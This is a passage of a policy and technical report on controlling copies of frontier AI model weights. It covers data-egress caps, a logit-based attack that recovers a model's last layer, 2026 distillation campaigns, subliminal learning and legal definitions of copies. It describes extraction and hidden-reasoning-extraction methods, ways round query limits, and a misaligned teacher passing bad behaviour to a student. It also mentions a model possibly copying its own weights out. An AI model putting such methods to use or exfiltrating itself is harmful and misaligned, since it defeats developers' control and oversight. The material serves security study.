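*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) limits the amount of data leaving weight enclaves. This works only if covered models are "substantially larger than required outputs". Each organisation sets its own cap, based on the model's size and the organisation's threat model, so that theft would not be feasible "within acceptable time scales". The standard doesn't specify whether the model's size means that of the stored file or of the smallest working copy.

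For SL5, it makes sense to base the limit only on the smallest copy. The named adversary may have years and a billion dollars, so the cost of repairing a compressed model would be no obstacle. To keep a one-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model inside for three years, a developer could let out at most 114 MB a day, or 1.3 KB per second. That is about 19 million words of plain text, or 19,000 words a day for each of a thousand researchers, so the limit is realistic for internal work. It would be too low for a public chatbot, but the standard doesn't allow public access. If thieves could use a copy with only 0.1 bits per parameter, each researcher's share would fall to 1,900 words.

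Automated research could use up the allowance much faster than people do. The standard is mainly meant for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, where thousands of AI agents might produce code, logs and results around the clock. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-heavy systems inside the enclave, removing the model's written reasoning from answers before they leave, and sending out only summaries or plans for weaker models to carry out. A developer could test the condition before building anything by measuring how much data its agents send out today and comparing that amount with the allowance for the smallest copy.

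Even a perfectly calibrated cap limits only how much data leaves. The answers it allows out may still be enough to train another model to imitate the protected one.

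## Models trained on another model's outputs

Even if a developer keeps every weight file inside its own network, customers can save the model's answers. Saved answers are part of the uncontrolled material, U, so the developer's claim to control every copy fails if an adversary can combine them with a public model to build an equivalent within the adversary's budget.

Extraction uses a model's answers to work out the numbers in its weight files. Distillation uses the answers as examples to train another model (the student) to imitate the first (the teacher). Neither requires breaking into a server, whereas smuggling the weights out inside answers does.

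*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between fidelity and accuracy. A copy has fidelity if it gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, and accuracy if it performs as well as the original on a particular kind of task. Extraction usually aims for fidelity, while distillation usually aims only for accuracy, which may be all a thief needs.

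### Extraction of a single layer

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two commercial language models. This layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. The rest of the network reduces the user's text to a list of h numbers, g, and the last layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W · g

The vocabulary is much larger than h, the width of the model. In the largest LLaMA model, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and h is 8,192, so the 32,000 scores can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. Someone who sees enough complete sets of scores can count these ways to learn h. They can also recover W from the same data, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

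No company offered customers complete sets of scores, but some let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the scores from those two features. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models. Recovering the layer cost $4 for a model called ada and $12 for one called babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

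In the largest LLaMA model, the layer would contain about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total, and it cannot write text without the rest. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because those layers are not simple multiplications. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries it used.

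Later work has made progress mainly in theory. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. It does so in a simplified setting that it says has no immediate implications. *From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, still uses the 2024 attack as its example of exact extraction from a commercial language model. RAND's low scores for extraction therefore still look reasonable on public evidence, and most developers have more reason to worry about distillation.

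### The campaigns reported in 2026

AI companies commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and many sell it as a service. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model without permission. Four reports from 2026 describe such campaigns: Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

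The table lists the three companies' claims. An exchange is one request and its answer. All three compete with the companies they accuse or might accuse, and Anthropic also uses its February account to argue for controls on chip exports to China.

| Source of the claim | Accused | Volume | Accounts | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
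| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds, part of the same 24,000 | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Part of the same 24,000 | Coding and tool use |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
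| Google, February | Nobody named | Over 100,000 prompts | Not stated | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 requests on the two busiest days | Over 4,000 | Hidden reasoning |

These volumes don't measure how much the accused learned. OpenAI counted attempts to obtain its models' reasoning, which it said were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its own research software. One exchange may be a single step in a long coding task, so 151 million exchanges could contain far fewer complete worked examples. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports an earlier, much lower figure, which may cover a shorter period.

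Anthropic gives more detail about attribution than the other two. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through request metadata (information sent along with each request), and found that the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the requests matched the company's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is plausible evidence that employees of these companies used Claude heavily. But Anthropic didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions or work out how much each campaign improved the rival's model.

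OpenAI is more cautious about its September case. It was not sure the operators were a single actor, and did not publish how many of the 4,000 accounts had links to Moonshot. It had accused DeepSeek more firmly in a February memo to a US House committee. The News quotes OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain the outputs of American models for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

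Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its progress. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the company attributed the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture. That denial concerns only one model, and even if it is true, Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers and gained little from them, or used them for something else.

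Some evidence comes from outside the companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. These show Chinese companies and universities using American models to prepare training data, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This supports the general claim that the practice is common, but not the figures for any particular campaign.

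### Government action

The US government has issued more warnings than punishments. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent a memo accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which lists organisations that American companies may not export certain goods to without a licence. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official cited by The Straits Times.

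Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight company on the list over distillation. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule doesn't stop anyone from saving a chatbot's answers, but it can make it harder to train a large student model on them.

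### How close a student comes

Controlled studies give better evidence of what distillation achieves, because the researchers know the teacher, the student and the training examples. *DeepSeek-R1*, published by DeepSeek in January 2025, describes training several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems solved by the company's own R1 model. The table shows percentage scores on AIME 2024 (a competition for strong school mathematicians), MATH-500 (easier competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four possible answers) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

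| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning and no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest student reached 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but only 26 per cent on programming. A developer that tested the student only on MATH-500 might conclude that it had lost a near-equivalent of R1. In the last row, DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error instead, and it did much worse, which gives an idea of what the teacher contributed.

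Far fewer examples can be enough for a narrow skill. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 problems with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, selected 1,000 of them, and trained a public model with 32 billion parameters. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. Making the model reason for longer raised its score to 56.7 per cent, one question short of Gemini's 60.0. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3 per cent, hardly better than the 50.0 per cent from training on 1,000.

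The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. It would cost about $14 at two dollars per chip-hour, the rate used to estimate Olmo 3's cost. Even RAND's weakest attacker, with a budget of $1,000, could afford that, but might lack the skill to choose the examples. The price is low because the public base model had already learned most of the mathematics from its own training. In the notation for closure, m(U) falls when open-weight models improve, even if the teacher's outputs reveal nothing new.

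The choice of examples also affects the result. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to select questions, teachers and answers. Their 7-billion-parameter student, trained on 1.2 million examples, beat DeepSeek's student of the same size by 17 points on a programming test and 21 on GPQA Diamond. A teacher that scored lower than R1 produced better training examples. A developer therefore can't judge the danger of distillation from the quality of its own model or from the number of answers someone has collected.

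All three studies used teachers that showed their reasoning and tested short problems with definite answers. They provide little evidence about the long coding tasks that the 2026 campaigns targeted. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can substantially improve such abilities with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It also says that a student can become more capable in biology or computer intrusion even if the exchanges contain little about either. If that is right, a developer can't prevent the spread of a dangerous ability just by training its model to refuse dangerous questions.

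### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke a strict format and trained another copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. That student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. A teacher trained to behave badly also passed on some of its bad behaviour through numbers alone.

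The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Two OpenAI models did affect each other, but they reportedly started from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited result for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If the teacher changes slightly, a small enough training step on any of its outputs will not move the student away from the teacher, and will usually move it closer.

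In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small image classifier, the teacher, on handwritten digits. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher learned only from the teacher's extra, meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit or a digit label during training, yet it identified more than half of the digits in a test.

This changes little for most rivals, because they use their own base models and learn from the answers only in the ordinary way. It matters more if someone has obtained the teacher's base checkpoint, because they might gain more by training it on the finished model's answers than a rival with a different base would. Nobody has shown this for advanced abilities in a large model, and the experiments mostly tested simple preferences and behaviour. Still, the possibility gives a developer another reason to guard early checkpoints,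 and a reason not to rely on filtering the content of answers.

### Is a distilled model a copy?

People who argue about distillation often use "theft" and "copy" without agreeing on what a claim of control is for. Suppose a teacher model scores 80 in both coding and biology, and a student model trained on its answers scores 78 in coding and 35 in biology. There are three positions on whether the teacher's developer has lost control of a copy.

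On the security view, the student counts as a copy. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an American think tank, treats unauthorised distillation as a threat to national security. The best argument for this view is that an attack does the same harm whether the attacker's model was stolen or trained to imitate the original. Anthropic considers the student unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so it may even be more dangerous than its teacher. In the example, calling the student a copy is right if the developer fears that people will use the model to break into computer systems, because the student is almost as good at coding. It is wrong if the developer fears biological weapons, because the student fails at biology.

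The second view is that a student counts only if it performs well enough. According to ASIS International, the Kratsios memo warned of products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks", which leaves open how they compare on everything else. A threshold handles such cases if it is set for a specific ability. If the threshold is five points below the teacher's score, the student passes in coding and fails in biology. An average would hide the pass in coding, because the student's overall score of 56.5 is far below the teacher's 80. This view is hard to apply because the developer needs a good test for each ability it worries about and has to repeat the tests whenever someone improves the student.

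The third view treats the student as a separate product, however well it scores. LawAI, an institute for law and AI, argues that "theft" is the wrong word because the distiller never gets into the developer's systems or sees the weights. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) asks policymakers not to confuse legitimate development techniques with misappropriation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that advocates fear treating distillation as theft could restrict open-weight models, including independently developed ones. This view is right that the student's files are not the teacher's files, though how the law should treat them is a separate matter. But a developer that relied on this view would report full control while strangers used a model that codes nearly as well as its own.

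The threshold view fits a security claim best, provided that the developer sets a threshold for each dangerous ability. A rival's student should stay out of the protected set even if it passes a threshold, because the developer cannot guard a model on someone else's computers. The rival's student is instead evidence that m(U) has fallen below the adversary's budget. If the developer trains a student itself, for example to offer customers a cheaper model, it should protect the student's weights if they pass a threshold.

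The protected set should also include stored answers and reasoning that would help someone train an equivalent model. A developer may hold millions of its model's worked solutions in logs and training data. Anyone who steals them doesn't need fraudulent accounts to collect the model's outputs, and they take up much less space than the weights.

### Query limits and detection

A developer could limit how many requests each customer makes, but this works poorly against someone with many accounts. OpenAI's 16,000 suspicious requests averaged about four per account. Tom's Hardware also reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Any limit low enough to stop that would make the service useless to ordinary customers. At Alibaba's reported peak, each account made more than 800 requests a day. A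 limit could have slowed that campaign, but it would also affect programmers whose coding agents send hundreds of requests.

Companies can instead look for patterns across accounts. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find customers who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or produce large amounts of synthetic data. Legitimate researchers do all three, so some of them will attract suspicion. Stricter identity checks also burden legitimate users. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

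Banning accounts also doesn't recover the answers they have already collected. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic says rivals also buy saved conversations from the resellers that give customers in China access to Claude. A rival can therefore obtain answers without sending any requests itself, and checks on new requests won't detect this.

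Limits on the interface have a clearer effect on extraction. Carlini and colleagues found their attack ten times cheaper when customers could both adjust token scores and see probabilities. Allowing only one at a time makes the attack more expensive while keeping both features available. Removing score adjustment would offer more protection, but some developers use it to keep a model's answers in a required format.

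### Hidden reasoning and altered outputs

Since a model's reasoning makes good training material, companies now hide most of it. Google, for example, usually shows customers a summary. This has made distillation harder but not impossible. Anthropic describes a test in which one laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for obtaining Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. In July 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, then found that the same attacks no longer worked after the companies responded.

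Customers also lose the ability to check how the model reached an answer. One of Anthropic's new protections, which Zhou lists among the company's October measures, stops them from changing earlier parts of a conversation, so programs that shorten or correct a conversation before continuing it may need changes.

Some defences change the visible text so that students learn less from it. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its defences can make a student perform worse, but does not publish by how much. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that nudges the teacher towards tokens from which a stand-in student would learn badly. On two sets of mathematics problems, students trained on the altered reasoning did clearly worse than students trained on ordinary reasoning from an equally accurate teacher. Stronger alteration also made the teacher less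 accurate. Since a company can't always tell distillers from honest customers, those customers would receive some of the altered answers too.

There are signs that the defences slow rivals down, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the chip restrictions. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, treats both as threats to Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would probably take effect sooner, because they interfere with post-training, while limits on computing power would mainly hold back large pre-training runs.

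The surest defence is to keep the model from the public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is publicly available. Under the SL5 draft, a developer might sell the public only a weaker model. Outsiders could then train only on that model's answers, unless an approved user passed on answers from the stronger one.

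## How laws and codes define a copy or derivative

Legislators have to define in advance when a distilled or altered model counts as a copy, in words that a court can apply to files nobody has made yet, whereas a developer can choose its own test and change it later. Six texts contain an attempted definition or rely on one.

| Text | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024, never in force |
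| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed and amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Export classification 4E091, United States | Issued in January 2025, but the government has a policy of not enforcing it |
| Commerce Department directive on two Anthropic models | In force from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, European Union | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |

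The state laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, and the export rules are meant to keep advanced models from hostile governments. The EU code helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. None of the six was written to support a claim to control every copy, so a developer that borrows one of their definitions also takes on its gaps.

### "Covered model derivative" in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the bill. It defines a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. It then lists four kinds of "covered model derivative":

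- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone has changed after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy that someone has combined with other software.

Because the definition of a derivative includes exact copies, duties concerning derivatives would have applied to them too. Responsibility for a fine-tuned copy would have depended on the amount of fine-tuning. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept a duty to take reasonable care over the risks of the altered copy, even if a stranger had altered it.

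The definition of a fine-tuned derivative seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it applies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, a condition the drafters probably carried over from the definition of a covered model. The law firm Foley & Lardner mentions no minimum cost in its summary of the bill. On the literal reading, an untouched copy would be a derivative, but a copy fine-tuned for $14 would be neither a derivative nor a covered model. A court might have rejected this reading, since it would have let anyone escape the definition with a few minutes of training.

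### Why "full shutdown" stopped at the developer's own copies

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the model's training and ceasing to run the model and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". The bill's requirement to protect derivatives against theft had the same limit.

A developer can't shut down a model running on a stranger's computer, so if the duty had covered every derivative, nobody could have published the weights of a covered model and still complied. The limit made the duty possible to meet, but it also meant that a developer could complete a full shutdown while a thief kept running a stolen copy. The bill also didn't require the developer to delete any files, because a full shutdown only ends "operation".

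The bill does not define "controlled", which matters when a developer's model runs on someone else's machines. A developer whose model runs on Amazon's Bedrock might control that copy through its contract, but the developer has no access to the accounts the model runs in and would have to ask Amazon to stop it. The copy that OpenAI planned to install at Los Alamos is a harder case, because the laboratory runs the computer and might have its own reasons to keep the model running.

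### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto of SB 1047, California passed SB 53, which an analysis by the California Legislature calls much narrower, with transparency as its main tool. SB 53 became Chapter 138 of the state's 2025 statutes on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law has no category of derivatives. It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards that total.

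Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording covers insiders, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard partly excludes. But the law doesn't set a level of security or specify the attacker's resources. A developer must describe its protections and follow its own description, so it could satisfy this requirement with weak protections if it describes them accurately.

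The meaning of "unreleased" is also not always clear. Weights that anyone can download are released, and those of a model that customers can reach only through an API presumably are not. Meta's LLaMA would have been hard to classify in its first week, when only approved researchers could download its weights.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A criminal group could therefore steal a company's best model, and the company would have nothing to report under that clause until somebody was hurt. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have counted any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Its definition was more useful for tracking how many copies have escaped, because the state would have heard about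 a dangerous theft before the harm occurred.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, had a broader definition of a frontier model, which included models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model. According to a law firm alert on JD Supra, this meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The clause was an attempt to put the threshold view of distillation into law, but it would have covered few of the student models in published studies, most of which cost far less than $5 million. The law also had no test for "similar" capabilities, and the clause would not have covered a rival that used a frontier model's answers to train a larger model.

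New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amending law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment deleted the distillation clause and the $100 million minimum training cost. It also changed the test for a large developer from how much a company spent on computing to whether the company and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

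MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with California's, so the two states' requirements on weights are probably similar. A distilled model now falls under either law only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

### The export classification for weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the most detailed definition. In January 2025 the agency added entry 4E091, for certain AI model weights, to its list of controlled technologies. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, with exceptions for many recipients based in the United States or 18 allied places. For most other destinations, the agency would have refused licences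 by default. It reasoned that weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion would be difficult to contain.

The entry controls the "parameters" of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and defines parameters as "any value learned during training". A technical note shows how to count. For a simple network, each training example takes about six operations per parameter, so the total is

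operations = 6 × parameters × training examples.

For a language model, an example is roughly a token. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data does not.

Published weights are exempt. The agency judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, and it knew of no open model above the threshold. A model derived from published weights is also exempt unless the extra training is large. The entry sets the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a reference amount, whichever is higher, but the agency's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵. The entry's figure is more likely to be intended, because it is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶.

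The reference amount comes from another exemption, which puts into law the argument that a secret model loses its security value once an equivalent is public. A secret model is exempt if its training took fewer operations than someone would need, with the best published methods, to match the most capable published model. As open models improve, more secret models become exempt without any change to the rule. But the comparison uses a combined score from widely used benchmarks, so a model that was only average overall but unusually good at designing pathogens could become free to export.

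The entry also covers distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter must count the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights are secret, the exporter must also count the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a small model from scratch with 10²⁵ operations, and 11 per cent of them use unpublished answers from a model with secret weights that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The total is then at least 3.1 × 10²⁶, so the small model needs a licence. If the share were 9 per cent, the total would be 10²⁵ and the small model wouldn't need a licence.

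AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces security conditions that recipients in some places would also have had to meet. They would have had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every interface. Any interface through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less would have had to be narrow and well defined, such as one that only accepts text and returns answers. The condition doesn't specify the precision of the extracted copy, which changes the data rate that matters. For a model with a trillion parameters, six months corresponds to about 127 KB per second for the 16-bit weights but only 8 KB per second for a copy at one bit per parameter.

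Exporters never had to comply with most of this rule, because the Trump administration announced before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule in June 2026 as subject to a non-enforcement policy. Companies don't currently have to follow the definition, but it is useful as a model for drafting.

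### When access counts as an export

US export controls can apply even when technology stays in the country. If a company in California reveals controlled technology to a foreign employee in its own office, the law generally treats this as an export to the employee's home country, called a "deemed export". The employee could take the knowledge home, so a rule that applied only to shipments would be easy to avoid. With model weights, the concern is more about what the employee can copy than what they remember.

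The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule made an exception for employees of companies based in the United States or the listed allied places, so a Chinese citizen working at an American AI company could generally have used the weights without a licence. The Commerce Department took a different position in June 2026.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including the company's own employees. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries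 such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

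The 2025 rule controlled the files and placed no new restrictions on using a model through an API. The directive treated use itself as an export, although a customer who only receives answers is not a holder. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control law.

Mayer Brown gives several reasons to doubt that the department had the authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the agency already had it. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, but applied the requirement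 to every foreign person in the world.

The 2018 export control act supports the department by allowing interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. But the critics have the better argument about remote access, because the department departed from its own published position. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The directive's withdrawal did not settle whether the department could issue another.

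The episode is a reason for anyone claiming to control every copy to keep one list of copies and another of permitted holders. On the morning of 12 June, Anthropic's foreign engineers were permitted holders under its own security rules. By evening, the company needed a licence to give them access, although the number of copies had not changed.

### The EU code's register of copies

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must protect models with "systemic risk" against cyberattacks. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can show that they comply, and those that don't sign it must do so another way.

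The code's signatories promise to set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should withstand. The goal must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. Unlike RAND's tiers, the code doesn't specify a budget or staff size for any of these attackers, and it mentions states only by implication. Two signatories could therefore both meet the code while one prepares for a gang with $10,000 and the other for an intelligence agency. Anthropic has signed the code, and its ASL-3 standard excludes some insiders, which the code may permit because it doesn't specify which ones a goal must cover. The code also counts the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights out.

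Its list of protections includes the most useful provision on copies in the six texts. A signatory should account for all copies of unreleased parameters by keeping a secure internal register of every device and location that stores them. It should also prevent copying to devices it doesn't manage, encrypt the parameters in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

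A register of devices would include backup servers and the portable drives that carry a model between sites, which the SL5 draft is unclear about. It would not show how many copies exist, since one server may hold forty checkpoints. A company also can't register a device it doesn't know about, so it still needs to search for stray copies. Keeping the register confidential makes sense because a thief could use it to find copies, but then outsiders can't check it.

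The code's security duties last until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. They don't apply to a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption resembles the one in 4E091, although the code leaves the comparison to the developer.

### Four artifacts under six texts

Suppose an American company spends $300 million training a secret model, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It makes a 4-bit copy to serve customers, keeps a checkpoint saved after 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and trains an adapter for $10,000. An outsider spends $1 million fine-tuning a public model on the secret model's answers. The table shows whether each text would treat these artifacts as the protected model, its weights or a derivative. The table's entries are interpretations of the wording, since no court has ruled on any of them.

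| Text | 4-bit copy | Early checkpoint | Adapter alone | Outsider's distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, as a derivative | Open | Open | No |
| SB 53 | Probably | Open | Open | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably | Open | Open | No |
| 4E091 | Yes | Open | Probably | Open |
| June 2026 directive | Probably | Open | Open | Open |
| EU code | Yes | Yes | Open | No |

The 4-bit copy is the easiest to classify. Under SB 1047, it counts as a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning. The 2025 export rule mentions quantization only in a note on weights produced abroad, but the Bureau of Industry and Security would have had no reason to treat American weights more leniently. None of the texts sets a minimum accuracy, so even a copy so compressed that it no longer works could count. Counting it would be a mistake but would not weaken security, because the company would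 only be guarding a useless file.

The early checkpoint is harder to classify. The American texts measure a model by the operations used to train it, and this checkpoint has used half the threshold amount. A company could argue that it is a small model outside the law, and a regulator could answer that its weights belong to the large model still in training. SB 53 partly supports the regulator, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model, but it doesn't say when the weights begin to count. The uncertainty lasts longest for a model that only just passes the threshold. If a run takes 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations in total, a checkpoint from 9.9 × 10²⁵ is 94 per cent trained and still below the threshold. The EU avoids the problem because its code covers a model's whole life cycle, which begins with the main pre-training run under the European Commission's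 guidelines.

None of the texts appears to mention adapters. SB 1047 covers a "copy" of a model that someone has fine-tuned, and an adapter without its base model isn't a copy of a model. The definition in 4E091 fits better, because an adapter consists entirely of values learned during training, and the rule doesn't require a file to contain all of a model's parameters. By the same reasoning, it would cover a single shard. A company that copied its protected set from any of the other five texts would have to add adapters itself.

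The distilled model is outside the state laws because its own training is too small, and outside the EU code because it belongs to someone else. Under 4E091, the text allows two readings of the ten per cent rule for a student that starts from a public model. If the exporter counts all the operations that ever went into the student, the fine-tuning is a tiny share and the secret teacher's training doesn't count. If the exporter counts only the additional training, all of it used the teacher's answers, so the teacher's 3 × 10²⁶ operations are added and exporting the student requires a licence. An outsider could avoid the question by publishing the teacher's answers before training on them, since the rule applies only to unpublished data.

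## Showing that no copy remains

However a law or code defines a copy, a developer that claims to control every copy of a model also claims that none exists outside its list. It can prove that it has a copy by producing the file, but it can't produce anything that proves no other copy exists. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has faced this problem in several cases since 2021 in which it ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained personal data. Each order had to specify what the company must destroy and what evidence it must provide afterwards.

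### Orders to destroy models

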